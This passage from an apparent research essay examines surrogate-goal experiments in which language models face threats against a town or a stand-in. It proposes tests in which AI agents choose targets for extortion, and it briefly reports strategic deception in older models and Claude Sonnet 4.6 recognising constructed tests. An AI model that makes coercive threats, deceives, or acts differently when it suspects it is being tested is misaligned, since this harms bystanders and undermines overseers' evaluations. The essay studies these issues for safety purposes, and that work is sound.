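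The translator also has to choose the right threat. In the scenarios, the context usually suggests what the threatener would otherwise have done, but in a real dispute, $900,000 might pay for a blackout or a mild advertising campaign. If the translator picks the advertising campaign, the target will refuse more often and the threatener will do better by threatening the town.

### How close the match has to be

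A gap of three percentage points is small for a language model, but it can leave the town as the target. In the worked example, the threatener switches to the surrogate only if the target concedes to surrogate threats at least 69.7% of the time. At 67%, a surrogate threat would be worth only 67 even if carrying it out took nothing from the threatener's payoff. The threat against the town is worth the same, so the threatener would have no reason to switch.

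The margin is wider when carrying out a threat hurts the threatener more. If cutting the power reduced the threatener's payoff by 100 instead of 10, a target that conceded to 67% of surrogate threats could still draw the threatener to the surrogate with a discount of a little over 18%.

The squared error also hides the direction of the gap. Suppose three models each concede to 70% of threats against the town, and all miss that rate by three points when they face surrogate threats:

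| Rate of conceding to surrogate threats | Squared error | Expected harm to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 67% in every scenario | 0.0009 | 300 |
| 67% in half the scenarios, 73% in the rest | 0.0009 | 150 |
| 73% in every scenario | 0.0009 | 0 |

All three models get the same score, but the first gives the town no protection and the third protects it completely, if threateners know the rates. A study concerned with hostages should therefore report how often the model concedes less to the surrogate threat than to the original one. Developers who cannot match the two exactly should have the model concede slightly more to the surrogate threat, though their side would then lose more through concessions.

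A tester would need roughly 220,000 answers to each threat to distinguish 69.7% from 70% with reasonable confidence. A threatener that has watched only a few hundred negotiations could not tell the difference and would have to rely on what it had heard about the target. But a threatener with its own copy of the model could test it as often as it liked.

### Bystanders in the scenarios

Some of the scenarios and prompt examples involve outsiders. In one, the United States government threatens an exporting company with sanctions that could also severely affect the economies of the countries where it operates. In another, an airline threatens to cancel its flights between Miami and Fairbanks unless the airport lowers its landing fees. Local workers and airline passengers would be better off if these threateners burned money instead, but the study measured only whether the target gives in.

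Under the prompt, the model must also work solely for its user and "not consider the values and preferences of other agents." A threat to hurt strangers therefore matters only if it would harm the user or if the user would mind. If the user's values aren't specified, the model should assume those of a typical human, which presumably include some concern for strangers. The clearest examples of hostages in the prompt are people the user loves, such as a kidnapped child or a family threatened by a thief. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how an AI would respond if it cared about people in general.

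The researchers labelled 69 of the 101 scenarios as ones in which carrying out the original threat would be immoral, for example because it would physically harm someone or spread falsehoods. These labels don't show whether the threat would harm bystanders. Spreading false rumours about David's restaurant would be immoral even if it hurt only David, and the airline example is labelled as not immoral even though cancelling the Miami flights would inconvenience passengers.

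In a separate fine-tuning test, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 only on the 69 scenarios with this label and tested it on the 32 without it, to see whether the surrogate goal would carry over to a different kind of threat. The reverse test would be more useful for hostage cases. Developers will find it easier to train an AI on ordinary commercial threats than on realistic threats to kill people, so they need to know whether behaviour learned from commercial threats carries over to threats to kill.

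Another label marks scenarios where giving in would be immoral, such as when the threatener demands that the target physically hurt a third party. Even in these scenarios, the main measure counts it as a success if the model gives in equally often under both threats, so a model that agreed to hurt somebody 40% of the time under each would get a perfect score.

The definition of burned money is also narrow. The detection prompt covers only banknotes that belong to the threatener. The researchers' instructions list sending money to an abandoned account, where it would be lost, as an example of a pointless threat. This is close to the cleaner stand-in, sending digital money to an account nobody can open. Developers who preferred that stand-in would have to change the prompts, and threateners would need to know which kind of destruction the target minded.

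The study does not test whether threateners switch to threatening the surrogate goal. The threats are fixed texts, so no threatener compares its options or doubts that the surrogate goal is real. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with surrogate threats and with original ones. This would show whether the surrogate goal is as profitable to threaten as the original, but a threatener might still not notice or trust the opportunity.

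### Newer models

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before they published the results, and used a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models follow long instructions much more reliably, so the single prompt might now work better. They may also refuse more threats outright, which would make a surrogate goal easy to build but pointless. Nobody seems to have published the same test on newer models.

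In the April 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni reports an informal impression that models at the time were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial background material. Models have improved since. This weakness matters for hostages because a threatener that cannot follow the argument for the stand-in will probably threaten people instead.

The agenda proposes tests for several failures. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment that rules out an SPI, such as deploying a subagent that can only cut the power. It might misapply a definition it has just read, or reject an SPI because it misunderstands the other side's incentives. It might also be far too confident about questions that experts still dispute, or make a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs despite having the time and tools.

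DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes an evaluation workflow and roughly defines which mistakes count as unambiguously bad. The focus on clear mistakes is meant to limit the risk that attempts to fix them will change how models bargain in other ways. DiGiovanni plans to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to subagents. The plan also includes testing whether models do better when given good material about SPIs.

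According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk has posted a brief report on its first evaluations of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. At the time of the update, the Center was still building a benchmark for understanding and reasoning about SPIs, and very limited staff capacity was slowing the work.

In August, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presented a broader measure. It combines three benchmarks of the kind of argument used in philosophy and in thinking about AI's future, where practical experiments offer little feedback. A high score would be encouraging, but a model could argue well about philosophy and still choose the wrong threat in a negotiation.

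### How to test the protection of bystanders

A direct test needs a threatener that can choose its target and a simulated town that can lose power. At first, the threatener could be a language model and the target a simple program. The program would concede to 70% of threats against the town, and the experimenters would vary how often it conceded to threats to burn money. They would tell the threatener both rates and what each threat would cost. In theory, the threatener should switch to threatening to burn money when the program concedes to about 69.7% of those threats. If it switched only at 80%, developers would have to make surrogate threats much more profitable than the theory suggests.

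In further runs, the experimenters could withhold the rates and let the threatener read the target's prompts, study past negotiations or hear about the surrogate goal from the developer. In some runs the goal should be fake, to test whether threateners can tell. The threatener should also be free to make no threat, or to threaten the town and the money together, which worries Baumann. It could also have private reasons to want a blackout. In Baumann's model, a larger discount would then attract more threateners but reduce the target's bargaining power, and the experimenters could measure both effects.

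The next stage would replace the program with a real model, because arrangements that work in theory or among people can fail between AI agents. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports an example. Hold-up occurs when one party invests in a deal and the other then uses this to demand better terms. A renegotiable contract had encouraged investment in an experiment with humans, but it failed to protect the investment when two AI agents played the game. A suitably priced contract that ruled out renegotiation protected it every time.

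Smith and colleagues' simulated office would be a convenient starting point, since it already has tools that put named people at risk. Experimenters could give the requesting agent a budget it could burn. They would also need a reviewing agent that sometimes yields to threats and a requesting model that will make them.

The experimenters should mainly measure harm to all bystanders, not only hostages, with and without the surrogate goal. They should also count threats, in case the surrogate goal makes extortion more common.

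Measuring harm directly could take far fewer runs than measuring tiny differences in concession rates. If 30% of negotiations without a surrogate goal ended in a blackout, about 120 negotiations in each condition would usually be enough to detect a fall to 15%. These negotiations would have to cover many different scenarios, because repeating one scenario 120 times would reveal little about others.

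Newer models may also realise that the town isn't real. In *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that the dilemma was constructed. It didn't show a pattern of deception found in older models, which could be due to better training, recognition of the test, or both. If a threatener spares the town because it suspects an experiment, we learn nothing about the stand-in from that run. Comparing runs with and without the surrogate goal would help, provided the threatener still attacks the town in some of the runs without it.

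If the stand-in works when there is only one target AI, the experimenters could add two more AIs that care about the same town. They could then give the three AIs either separate stand-ins or a shared one, and test whether separate stand-ins lead the threatener to threaten the town again.
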